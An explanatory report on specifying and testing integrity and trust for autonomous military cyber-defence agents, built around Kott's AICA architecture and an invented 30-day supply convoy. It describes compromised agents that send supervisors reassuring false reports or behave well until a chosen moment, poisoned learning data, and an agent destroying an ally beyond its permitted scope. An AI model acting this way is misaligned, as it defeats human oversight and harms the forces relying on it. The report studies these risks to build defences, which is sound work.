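# Integrity and trustworthiness requirements for autonomous military agents that learn, cooperate and operate for long periods

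## What these agents are and what has to be assured

An autonomous military agent is software, on its own or inside a machine, that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts to reach assigned goals without a person directing each step. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), Alexander Kott, then at the US Army Research Laboratory, sorted the agents he expected on the ground battlefield of 2035 to 2050 into seven types. Three are physical: vehicles that move supplies and soldiers across rough country, munitions that pursue authorised targets, and small robots that collect information. The other four are programs that interpret that information, draft and monitor plans, manage tactical networks, or defend computers against attack. Kott singled out the cyber-defence agent because all the others run on computers that an enemy will try to break into, and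 none of them can defend those computers.

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is hard to assure because it is meant to act without supervision, learn from the malicious software (malware) it meets, work with other agents and remain on its host persistently. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019) places the agent on a single platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone, and assumes that malware has, or probably has, reached at least one of the computers on board. The agent cannot rely on help from a distant operations centre, because the enemy may jam the radio or the platform may keep radio silence to avoid detection. Any crew will seldom have the skill or time to help. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) adds that sophisticated malware may cut or fake the link to the centre as one of its first actions.

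The agent therefore starts work after the break-in. It has to find the malware and then destroy or weaken it, which may mean deleting software on a computer that steers a vehicle. Kott and colleagues limit such destructive actions to the computer the agent runs on and put them under rules of engagement, which are orders stating what actions the agent may take, against what and when. They concede that the agent may still "break" the computer it defends, and argue that this risk has to be balanced against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Errors by the agent may stop the vehicle, whereas errors by most present security tools waste analysts' time, because those tools raise alerts and leave the repair to people. Kott calls the new agent "a doer, not merely a watcher".

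### Five functions and one attack

The architecture divides the agent's work into five functions: sensing, planning and action selection, collaboration, action execution, and learning. An episode by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, reprinted in an appendix to the architecture, shows most of these functions in use. In it, three agents on neighbouring devices, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, defend against one piece of malware, Red-35. The episode lasts about 28 seconds, though the timings only illustrate the sequence of events.

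In sensing, the agent collects data from the host and from itself, and compares them with stored patterns to identify anomalous or risky states. Blue-17 scans network packets and device logs. It misses Red-35's entry at 0.1 seconds, but at 0.2 seconds it detects suspicious activity and classes it as a probable compromise.

In this case, Blue-17 collaborates next, because it requests confirmation before any destructive step. It sends an encrypted message, cut into fragments and mixed with ordinary traffic, to its command and control, the people and systems that direct the agent when communications allow. It has no answer by the third second, so it asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 for recommendations. Both receive the request, but no reply reaches Blue-17 before the waiting time runs out at ten seconds.

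Blue-17 must now plan alone. Its planning component searches a repertoire of responses for actions that could resolve the problem. Action selection then removes proposals that conflict with the agent's goals or the host's constraints, and adds precautionary steps. Since Blue-17 has little confidence in its own detection, it chooses to divert Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can observe the malware. Action execution carries this out at 12 seconds. In the general design, action execution also checks whether each step has run and what it has changed, and adjusts the plan if the result is wrong.

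A reply from Blue-23 finally arrives at 23 seconds, but its cryptographic signature is invalid. Blue-17 infers that the enemy has taken over Blue-23, quarantines it, and overwrites it with a fresh copy of Blue-17.

The episode is only a sketch, but it moves from "may be compromised" to a settled fact in one step, with no further evidence. A bad signature could mean that Blue-23 was hijacked, that the message was damaged, or that an impostor used Blue-23's name. The agent also acts against another device, although the main body of the architecture allows destructive actions only on the agent's own. The agent may have destroyed a healthy ally even though every function ran roughly as designed.

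Learning plays no part in those 28 seconds. The agent learns by comparing what it achieved with what its goals called for, and this improves its other functions over time. In one simple version, the agent keeps a library of past episodes. When it has just taken two actions and is considering two more, it looks for a stored episode with the same four actions in the same order and reads off the value of the outcome, say 0.83. A false episode in the library would therefore mislead it. Kott and colleagues leave open how much learning should happen during a mission. The agent might not learn at all and rely on databases loaded beforehand. It might learn only in order to report on enemy malware, with no effect on its own behaviour. Or it might learn in full, changing its databases, goals and policies as its surroundings change, in which case the agent at the end of a mission would differ somewhat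 from the one that passed the tests.

The architecture also includes components for managing goals, for self-assurance and for the agent's own stealth and security. These components are the most directly relevant to trust and the least developed. The 2019 release does not describe how the agent monitors its own security, and it lists defining self-assurance as a research problem.

### Where the concept comes from

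NATO started the research group IST-152, "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience", in 2016. It brought together scientists from 11 countries and worked until September 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019). The group released the first version of its architecture in March 2018 and the second in September 2019.

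Its roadmap has three phases. The first, lasting about two years, would produce an agent that plans and executes responses on a small computer, and would compare the agent's plans with those of experienced human defenders. In the second, lasting about three years, the agent would learn to restore a system after the malware had changed its methods. Only the third, lasting three to four years, would address collaboration between agents, interaction with people, and the agent's stealth and trustworthiness. That order is understandable for research but would be a poor one for procurement, since a buyer could have a capable agent years before having grounds to rely on it.

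Kott acknowledged in his 2018 article that such an agent was beyond the AI of the day. It would have to learn in real time from a handful of observations, some of them planted by the enemy, on small computers with little power. So Théron and Kott judged in 2019 that the technology would not be available for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years. An international working group later continued the work, and Kott's 2023 book collects its main lines together with some early implementations. One of them, AICAproto21, responded with a defensive action when alerted to an attack. This is a real result, but it is far from the multi-step contest with adaptive malware that the architecture describes.

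### What is in use and what is planned

The agents that US Army Cyber Command now uses to operate and defend the Army's networks differ from that design in several ways. Some of the command's AI tools are watchers in Kott's sense. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI, which finds threats in the Army's store of network data, and GuardianGPT, which lets soldiers query that data in ordinary language. Soldiers still decide how to respond.

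Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people that the command formed in April 2026, builds agents in a fuller sense. It trains each one for a job that human specialists also hold, such as data engineer or host analyst. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reported that 17 agent elements were scanning the Defense Department's network every day by August. By October the task force had mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the Army's part of the live network, and that the command plans to loosen their restrictions gradually.

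Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that a human remained in the loop for all of these agents' work and that every team of agents checked in with a human team daily, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Ceder also gives Eubank's estimate that an agent can finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. If that is right, each daily check has to cover about three months of one person's output, which may be too much for anyone to read closely.

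The agents also do not appear to learn in use, although Eubank speaks of watching them "learn and grow". When one makes an error, staff correct its approach and train it further before returning it to duty, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. As for cooperation, the published accounts describe agents in complementary roles that answer to people, but do not describe agents negotiating a joint response among themselves.

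Project Griffin, an Army pilot, would come closer to Kott's doer. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* reports that the project calls for agents that carry out defensive actions themselves, including changing firewalls and patching vulnerabilities, with an audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the work, valued at a combined $2.6 million according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The capability is still in development. Its kill switch also works only if an operator can reach the agent, which is a reasonable assumption on a staffed network but much less so on a vehicle under jamming.

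The proposed US Autonomous Warfare Command concerns drones and robots more than cyber-defence software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to speed their adoption across the services (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A memo of 30 November sets a date of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. If the plan succeeds, cyber-defence agents will have many more uncrewed platforms to protect.

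### Seven vehicles for thirty days

The running example is an invented mission in which seven uncrewed ground vehicles carry supplies for 30 days. Each vehicle has several computers, for steering, navigation, radio and battle management, and one cyber-defence agent that can handle all of that vehicle's cyber defence by itself. The agents can contact headquarters and one another only intermittently. The setting is plausible, since the US Army has selected five companies to work on uncrewed ground vehicles for supply distribution, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*.

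Malware could infect the vehicles before they leave. Kott and colleagues describe infected maintenance equipment that passes malicious code to a vehicle's management system during a routine check. In their example, the vehicle is still in camp when the agents raise the alarm, and a maintenance team finishes dealing with the malware. On the sixteenth day of the invented mission, the vehicles may be out of reach of any such team.

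### Integrity, trustworthiness and trust

The architecture uses "trustworthiness" in more than one sense. Its security appendix links the term to evidence about the integrity of the agent's software, which a hardware component can supply by measuring the code at start-up. The next appendix links it to the quality of the agent's decisions. Anyone specifying or testing an agent needs separate terms for these.

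Agent integrity means that the agent's code, model, memory, goals and identity are those its authority approved, and have changed only in approved ways. Trustworthiness means that the agent meets its requirements and stays within its limits under the stated conditions, including attack. Trust is the willingness of a person or another agent to rely on the agent, and it may be more or less than the agent deserves.

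Suppose that the agent on the first vehicle is exactly the software its authority approved. On day 4 it mistakes a legitimate steering program for malware and deletes it. The vehicle stands still, even though every integrity check passes. The agent on the second vehicle did well in all its tests, but an attacker has since compromised its integrity by rewriting its goals. It is still competent at finding and removing software, but it now removes the programs that the vehicle needs.

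A technician could also load an unapproved correction into the third agent just before departure, and the correction could happen to work. The agent may then meet every requirement for the full 30 days, but it has still lost its integrity. Nobody can simply carry over the earlier test results, because they belong to a different version of the agent.

Users can trust an agent too much or too little. Headquarters may stop reading the reports of an enemy-controlled agent after three quiet weeks, or switch off a sound agent after a single false alarm on day 2. In his 2023 book, Kott expects users to build trust gradually by observing the agent's behaviour over time and in many events. Army Cyber Command can do this through its daily checks. But headquarters will see few of the events on the seven vehicles, and the first serious attack may come while nobody is watching.

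## Deciding what must be settled before deployment

People can justify relying on a machine by checking its important properties before anyone uses it, or by observing how it performs under supervision. Most equipment gets some of both. Trust by design is the view that people must rely mainly on the checks before deployment for an autonomous military agent, because supervision will often come too late or not at all.

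The argument has five premises: communications fail or the enemy fakes them, events move faster than people can react, nobody on board is an expert, the agent may take destructive actions, and the enemy attacks the agent itself. They come from the IST-152 work, which focused on vehicles, ships and drones, and some fit other agents badly.

### Testing the five premises

Kott and colleagues expect that remote control of the agent will often be impossible, but they provide for a controller to observe and direct the agent, and even update its software, when a link exists. The agent therefore has to be able to work without a link at any moment, though it may sometimes have one. A faked link is worse than a lost one, because headquarters can tell when reports stop arriving but may not realize that the enemy wrote the ones it receives.

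The premise does not fit agents at fixed sites. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of an IST-152 workshop in Prague, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expect such agents to have enough power, processing capacity and connectivity for the most complicated tasks. Army Cyber Command's network agents, which check in with people daily, are in roughly that position. The report also leaves open whether an agent is worth the extra training and certification where links are unreliable and decisions must be accurate under all conditions, so one option is not to deploy it.

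The premise about speed is true of some attacks. If someone takes control of a fast-moving car, a response has to come within seconds. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* reports that Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber, said in August 2026 that AI agents now cut the time needed for reconnaissance and writing attack code from months or years to minutes and seconds. But Hensley was describing how fast an attacker can prepare, not how long a defender has to respond once malware is on board. The defender may have only a second if the malware seizes the brakes, but may have days if it quietly collects route data, and then a person could decide what to do.

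Automation can leave people too little time to intervene. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes "tight coupling", in which one action directly causes another and leaves people little time, visibility or opportunity to step in. On a supply vehicle, an agent might reinstall the navigation software, which restarts the steering computer, which stops the vehicle in the road. Even if each step were reasonable, the sequence could finish before anyone saw the first message.

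Cyber experts are scarce, and an uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board, but a large warship could carry a specialist and an operations centre has many. Even a crew without cyber skills may have information that the agent lacks. A driver who cannot recognise malware will still know that the vehicle is halfway across a bridge and that this is a bad moment to restart the steering. On crewed vehicles, the agent could therefore leave the timing of some actions to the crew.

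The premise about destructive actions does not apply to software that only raises alerts or drafts plans. Kott compares the cyber-defence agent to a robot that has to be given a chain saw. How much a destructive action matters depends on whether it can be undone. Staff can restore a program that the agent has quarantined (moved to where it cannot run), but they may not be able to restore one it deleted without a backup. Engineers can also physically remove some of the agent's powers. The workshop report suggests separating weapons from the part of the system that the agent can reach, so that even a rogue agent could not fire them and nobody would have to rely on its judgement about when to shoot.

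The last premise, that the enemy attacks the agent, applies to almost every military agent, including those on staffed networks. Such attacks also directly undermine supervision, because a supervisor learns about the agent largely from the agent's own reports, and a compromised agent can send reassuring ones. A compromised agent may also behave perfectly until the convoy reaches the place where the enemy wants it to stop. Even an uncompromised agent has to hide much of its activity from malware, which may reduce what its supervisors can see.

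All five premises hold for the agents on the seven supply vehicles. One or two hold for an agent that works on a staffed network and can take only reversible actions, and that agent could earn much of the trust it needs while in service.

### Whether people should intervene

Kott argues that having a person take over from a risky machine would probably do more harm than good. He gives the example of a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The passenger should not grab the wheel, because they have driven less since buying the car and are probably less alert than the driving system. He thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defence. Cars were at least designed for human drivers, whereas the volume of data and the speed of events inside a computer are far beyond what a person can follow.

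The analogy is persuasive for a split-second takeover of a system that is working properly, but it fails when the system is not. A passenger whose car has been hijacked should reach for the brake, and a military supervisor has to expect hijacking. The analogy also does not cover slow decisions, such as whether to wipe a computer on a parked vehicle. Kott gives no figures on how often human takeovers help or harm.

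He accepts some exceptions himself. The agent may have to contact a remote controller or enter a fail-safe mode, and it needs outside help if malware defeats it. For such cases he wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility to the remote centre and back.

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first live flight of autonomy software on a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to work with crewed ones. Maj. Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate one. The agent only had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a defined area, but it made an inappropriate turn. To reduce the risk of a mid-air collision, Search commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand. The intervention succeeded, but he had a working link, an expert on call and a safe alternative ready, and he warns that combat will not offer such controlled conditions.

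Search also explains why supervisors struggle to know when to step in. Agents are useful partly because they find solutions operators did not expect, so a surprising move may be a fault or a good idea. According to Search, the Air Force has no guidance that teaches operators to tell a smart agent from a broken one. Operators under stress will then discard whatever they do not understand.

Others hold that human judgement must remain, however fast the machine is. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and concluded that governance has to keep decisions about lethal force under human control. They report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the law of war into software have mostly failed. No practical method yet reproduces proportionality judgements, which weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. The 2017 workshop also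 envisaged a human with final authority over decisions with lethal implications. According to War on the Rocks, a US national security memorandum in June 2026 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command".

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, disagrees even about lethal decisions. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. But before the AI is given that decision, someone would have to show that it does better under the conditions of the actual mission. Even if the AI were more accurate, it would still be unclear who answers for a wrongful death.

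Much of this disagreement arises because Kott is thinking of technical actions that take seconds, while his critics are thinking of judgements about killing. A commander can partly satisfy both by making the judgement in advance and writing it into the rules of engagement, but this works less well when the right answer depends on facts that only emerge on the day. The boundary between the two kinds of decision is also not always clear, because deleting a steering program can kill someone if the vehicle is moving through a village. The designers of a cyber-defence agent therefore have to find out which of its ordinary actions could kill someone.

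### Trust that comes from watching

Kott warns against intervention but expects users to build trust by watching the agent, and the two positions are in tension. Someone has to deploy the agent before its users have that trust, and in places where they can seldom watch it. Kott suggests that the agent should explain what it did, how it decided and what information it used. Such an explanation would help when it reaches the users and the agent is sound.

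Users could also do much of their observing before the mission, so that what they see becomes part of the evidence available at deployment. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall considers simulations and exercises the key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft. However, an exercise contains only the attacks its organisers thought of.

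Press coverage in September 2026 treated airmen's trust as something the Air Force still had to build. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported on a drone defence panel where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond. Hiatt wants people in the loop at first, and later to start the loop and then stay outside it. He has an interest in selling such systems, and by trust he means the airman's readiness to press the button. A good demonstration could produce that readiness without showing that the weapon works against an enemy who interferes with it.

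*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute, also lists a trust deficit between operators and AI agents, alongside technical weaknesses and insufficient governance. But if operators merely trusted agents more, they might trust them too much. Cools and Maathuis describe people who over-trust a system and accept its wrong decisions, and people who under-trust it and constantly monitor or override it. More than half of the works they reviewed are position papers, so the review is better evidence that experts worry about both errors than of how often either occurs.

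Operators need to know where the agent is reliable. Search proposes using simulators to map its reliability task by task, and rating each task by how hard it is for the agent rather than for a person. In his example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human pilot would easily adjust the route, but the agent may cut across the corner to cover more ground. An operator who knew this beforehand could monitor the agent only at that corner.

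### What a clean record can show

Suppose that headquarters could watch all seven vehicles for every hour of the mission and saw no failure. The record would still show surprisingly little. Assume that the agents fail at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that a failure in one hour does not affect the chance of a failure in another. The probability of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). A clean record would be unlikely if λ were high, so it counts as evidence against high values. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

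e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

Seven agents running for 30 days accumulate 7 × 30 × 24 = 5,040 agent-hours. If none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/5,040, or about 6 failures per 10,000 agent-hours. A month without failures therefore doesn't rule out a rate at which the same seven agents would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 30 days.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 per hour would take about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or nearly five years for seven agents running day and night. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or nearly eight years. Even this target would still allow a failure in about one mission in twenty.

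Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing could not in practice confirm the very low failure rates it needs. To confirm a rate of 1 in a billion per hour, seven agents would have to run for about 49,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with almost no information about the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, that observer should give only even odds on another T hours without one.

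The calculation also makes a military agent look too reliable, because it counts hours without an attack as tests. Suppose that each of the seven vehicles is attacked twice during the month and that the agents handle all 14 attacks correctly. If p is the chance of mishandling an attack, the 95% upper bound on p comes from (1 − p)^14 = 0.05, which gives about 19%. Even this bound assumes that the next attack will resemble the last 14. The enemy chooses the attack, however, and one that works on one agent may work on all seven, since they run the same software. Headquarters may also miss some failures, because an agent that has overlooked well-hidden malware for a month still has a clean record.

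### When the agent changes

The 300,000 hours would have to come from one agent, or from versions that behave alike in the respects that matter. Search points out that even a vast amount of flawless training data will not prevent an error if the latest software update contains a bug. Suppose technicians install an update after 200,000 clean hours. They can keep counting those hours only if they have reason to think the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, for instance because it changed only the layout of the logs. Otherwise, they must start again from zero.

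An agent that learns raises this problem continually. If it changes how it chooses actions on day 9, its behaviour over the first eight days becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do next. The supervision Kott recommends has a similar effect, because it would let supervisors modify the agent's goals, criteria and constraints, or give it new examples to learn from, while it is running. Each adjustment may improve the agent, but it also weakens the evidence from its past behaviour.

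Changes in the task also matter. Search suggests that an agent trained to support ground troops from a rectangular area may switch more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops from an area of another shape. A human commander would probably expect the reverse. To judge which earlier hours still count, someone has to know from the agent's design and training what it responds to.

### Design assumptions can be wrong too

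Designers may also wrongly assume that the vehicles will never lose contact for more than three days, or that malware cannot reach the agent's cryptographic keys. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that rigorous testing can reduce errors but that error-free software is unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications. It adds that complex systems can fail through interactions between their parts. Kott concedes that his architecture is necessarily complex and that making it highly reliable would be difficult and expensive.

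This is a good objection to offering the design as proof that the agent will not fail. Littlewood and Strigini found that arguments from design, like testing, fell far short of supporting claims as strong as 1 failure in a billion hours. But design can support narrower claims that watching the agent cannot. Engineers cannot list everything a learning agent might do, but they may well be able to check every path through a small program whose only job is to refuse any command to delete the steering software.

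Designers can also write down their assumptions so that the agent or headquarters can check them during the mission. For example, if the design allows for three days without contact, the agent can count the days and restrict itself on the fourth. These checks cannot cover assumptions that the designers did not know they were making.

The workshop report suggests running several agents on critical systems, for example three implementations that vote on the next action. Voting protects the system only if the agents rarely make the same mistake at once, and agents trained on similar data may well do so. Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot show that the agents fail independently when the required failure rate is very low. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for evidence of independent failure and, without it, should not count three agents as three separate safeguards.

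### What to settle and what to leave

People must settle a question before departure if a wrong answer could cause lasting harm before anyone able to correct it found out. For the seven vehicles, these questions include which programs the agent may delete, quarantine or restart, and whether it may do so while the vehicle is moving. They also include what the agent does when contact ends, how it treats another agent that may be compromised, and which potentially lethal actions it may never take alone. If the agent learns during the mission, the authority responsible for it must decide beforehand what it may learn and which rules learning cannot change.

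Other matters need settling early because supervision depends on them. Headquarters needs a way to confirm that a report comes from the real agent and that the agent is still running approved software. It needs orders that the enemy cannot forge, a stop command that works whenever there is a link, and an agreed procedure for taking over and handing back control. It also needs a statement of the operating conditions (surroundings, tasks and threats) for which the evidence about the agent holds, so that people can tell when the mission has moved outside them.

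Supervisors can handle what is slow, visible and reversible. They can change the agent's priorities within approved limits, restore a quarantined file, review the agent's logs when a communications link is available, and decide whether the agent should have more freedom on the next mission. Supervisors can handle much more when agents operate on a staffed network, where Army Cyber Command's plan to loosen the agents' restrictions gradually is reasonable.

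On the supply mission, the authority might let the agent quarantine most programs by itself but never delete the steering software. If the agent suspects the steering software on day 16, it can request a stop in a safe place, preserve a copy of the evidence and wait a fixed time for headquarters. If a link comes up in that time, an officer can decide whether to replace the program. Otherwise, the agent follows the instruction the authority wrote for this case before the vehicles left.

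## Writing requirements that can be tested

The authority has to write down its pre-departure decisions in a form that a test team can check. Kott and colleagues list 17 requirements for the cyber-defence agent, and several bear directly on trust. The agent must resist compromise, function without outside support, follow its rules of engagement when it takes destructive actions, and weigh the risks and benefits of those actions. It must report data at a controller's request so that the controller can judge its trustworthiness. It should also collaborate with friendly agents and learn both during and between missions. Most of the other requirements concern stealth, planning, limited hardware, and what the agent can observe and influence on its platform.

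Kott and colleagues use "should" for collaboration, for learning and for the agent's ability to copy itself to another computer, and "shall" for the other 14 requirements. Specifications usually reserve "shall" for binding requirements. On that reading, a supplier could deliver an agent that neither learns nor collaborates and still comply with the list. The list was meant to guide an architecture, and general wording is good enough for that, but a buyer who has to accept or reject a finished agent needs more specific wording.

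### Rewriting one requirement

One of the 17 requirements is that the agent "shall be resistant to compromise". Suppose that testers attack an agent 20 times and take it over once, after 40 minutes. The supplier could still call the agent resistant, and the buyer could disagree, because the requirement does not specify who attacks, under what conditions, what counts as compromise, how often an attacker may succeed or whose tests count.

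The writer can begin by defining compromise as a loss of agent integrity, meaning any unapproved change to the agent. The requirement should also cover copying the agent's secret keys, which does not change the agent but would let an impostor use its identity. False data that enters the agent's memory through ordinary learning needs a separate requirement, because the software is then working as approved.

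The requirement might now be that no attacker shall alter the agent or copy its keys. This is clear but probably impossible to meet, since an enemy who captures a vehicle and has months to take it apart may well succeed. The writer therefore has to specify the attacker's access, knowledge and resources. The architecture already assumes malware on board, so there is little point in testing against a weaker attacker. For the supply vehicles, the attacker could be malware with administrator rights on any one computer, including the agent's own. Its developers have studied a copy of the agent's software, but they have no keys and no physical access to the vehicle.

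The requirement should also specify the operating conditions for the tests, which should use the vehicle's own computers under their normal workload, with no link to headquarters. An attack that fails on an idle laboratory machine may succeed when the computer is busy and the agent's checks run late.

The measure should be the share of attacks that succeed, because hours without an attack provide little evidence of integrity. The agent can defeat an attack by preventing any alteration to itself, or by detecting the alteration and entering fail-safe mode, a restricted state for an agent that can no longer be relied on. An attack therefore succeeds if an altered agent stays out of fail-safe mode for more than, say, ten seconds. An attack also succeeds if the attacker copies a key, because fail-safe mode cannot undo that.

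The threshold should follow from the harm that the authority is willing to risk. Suppose again that the seven vehicles face 14 attacks in the month, and that the authority accepts a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

1 − (1 − p)^14 = 0.10, so p ≈ 0.0075

The limit is therefore about 0.75% per attack. A 5% limit would allow a 51% chance of at least one successful attack during the mission.

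The last element is the evidence. By the same calculation as for a clean record, about 400 attacks without a success would show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.75%. Repeating one attack 400 times would prove very little, so the requirement also has to demand variety. The full version might be:

> When malware has administrator rights on any one of the vehicle's computers and the agent cannot contact headquarters, attackers with neither the agent's keys nor physical access to the vehicle shall succeed in no more than 0.75% of attempts. An attempt succeeds if it copies a key or leaves an altered agent active for more than ten seconds. Testers independent of the supplier shall show this with 95% confidence on mission hardware, using at least 40 attack techniques against the version that the vehicles will carry.

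Critics can now raise useful objections to the requirement, for example that ten seconds is too long or that a capable enemy will have stolen a key. The 95% confidence applies only to attacks like those the testers tried.

### Ten requirements for the supply mission

In the risk chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), Ligo, Kott and colleagues name three kinds of risk that autonomous cyber defense agents introduce: erroneous predictions or actions, tampering, and coordination failures. They warn that these risks could outweigh the ones the agents are meant to reduce. The table below covers them under decisions, integrity and cooperation, and adds learning and endurance because the agents on the supply vehicles may learn and must run for 30 days. The figures are invented. A real authority would set its own based on the potential harm and any government rules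 that apply.

| Area | Requirement | Evidence before departure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Attackers alter the agent or copy its keys in no more than 0.75% of attempts, under the conditions given above. | About 400 varied attacks by independent testers, with no success |
| Integrity | The agent carries out no order, update or change of goals without a valid signature from its authority. | Every message type with missing, altered, expired and repeated signatures; inspection of the code that checks them |
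| Decisions | The agent never deletes, stops or restarts steering or braking software while the vehicle is moving. | A check of every path through the program that releases the agent's commands |
| Decisions | The agent removes or isolates malware within 30 minutes, without help, in at least 90% of attacks. | 61 varied attacks, with no more than two failures |
| Learning | Nothing the agent learns alters its rules of engagement or its list of forbidden actions. | Proof that the learning software cannot write to them; comparison before and after a simulated month |
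| Learning | An enemy who controls 5% of the data the agent learns from raises its share of missed attacks by no more than 2 percentage points. | Two copies of the agent, only one of which has learned from false data, face the same 2,000 recorded attacks |
| Cooperation | An enemy-controlled agent with valid keys gets another agent to take an irreversible action in no more than 1% of attempts. | 300 varied attempts, with no success |
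| Cooperation | When other agents are silent, late or contradictory, the agent still chooses a response within 15 seconds in at least 99% of cases. | 300 varied cases, with no late choice |
| Endurance | Over 30 days, the agent stays within 10% of processor time and within its share of storage. | Seven 30-day runs on mission computers; limits that the operating system enforces |
| Endurance | The agent enters fail-safe mode without good cause less than once per vehicle in 30 days, on average. | The same seven runs, with no more than two such entries in total |

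The numbers of trials correspond to 95% confidence. For example, 300 trials with no failures show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 61 trials with two failures show that it is below 10%. If the agent needlessly entered fail-safe mode once a month on average, seven month-long runs would produce two or fewer such entries only about 3% of the time.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must respect at all times, from transient goals, which it achieves and then sets aside. Not changing the steering software while the vehicle is moving is an invariant goal, and removing a piece of malware is a transient one. A specification needs both, because an agent could respect every prohibition by doing nothing. The limit on needless fail-safe entries serves a similar purpose. Without it, an agent could meet the first integrity requirement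 by shutting down at every suspicion, and an enemy could disable it just by arousing suspicion.

Much of this evidence would come from simulation. In the testing chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, Richer and Standen warn of a "reality gap" between an agent's behavior in simulation and its behavior on real systems. The authority could require testers to repeat, say, one simulated attack in ten on a real vehicle and to explain every difference.

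### Where the requirements conflict

A supplier may meet one requirement in a way that violates another. If the authority does not resolve such conflicts, the supplier will, probably in whichever way is easiest to build.

**Stealth and reporting.** Kott and colleagues want the agent to stay hidden and to report on itself whenever a controller asks, but each report may reveal it to malware on the vehicle or to an enemy monitoring the radio. If the agent reports on a fixed schedule, headquarters notices when a report is missing, but the enemy gets a regular signal to look for. If it reports only on request or after an incident, it transmits less, but headquarters cannot tell whether a silent agent is still working. It could also store its records until the vehicle returns, which is the stealthiest option but the least useful for supervision. If the supply vehicles already send position reports,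 the agent could add a status block of constant size to each one, so that neither the timing nor the length of a message shows whether it has found anything. It should answer extra requests only from a controller whose identity it can verify, because an enemy could otherwise use requests to locate it.

**Learning during the mission.** Once an agent learns, its earlier test results become less applicable, and Kott and colleagues accept that certifying it will need new methods. The authority can forbid learning during the mission, which keeps the test results valid but leaves the agent with month-old knowledge by day 30. It can let the agent collect lessons and apply them only after headquarters has tested them, but that requires a communications link. It can allow limited learning, for example new patterns for recognising malware but no new responses. Or it can let the agent learn freely,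 which gives it the best chance against an enemy who changes methods but makes the earlier test results least applicable. Limited learning seems the most sensible choice for the convoy, but a bad pattern could match the navigation program and lead the agent to quarantine it. Testers would therefore have to include learned patterns when they test the agent's decisions.

**Cooperation against containment.** A compromised agent can use any channel through which agents help each other. Complete isolation stops a compromise from spreading this way, but each agent then has to discover every attack for itself. Kott and colleagues' example of the infected maintenance equipment gives a good reason to share warnings. Other agents warn the agent in the vehicle's communications system, which then refuses configuration changes, and the malware fails to take over a radio channel. Joint decisions could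 achieve more, since one agent may see only part of an attack, but they also give a compromised agent more influence. Letting one agent repair or replace another could save a vehicle that has lost its defender, but it could also destroy a healthy agent. On the supply mission, a requirement might allow warnings to make other agents more cautious but never to trigger an irreversible action. The authority would still need to limit that caution, or one compromised agent could halt all seven vehicles with false alarms.

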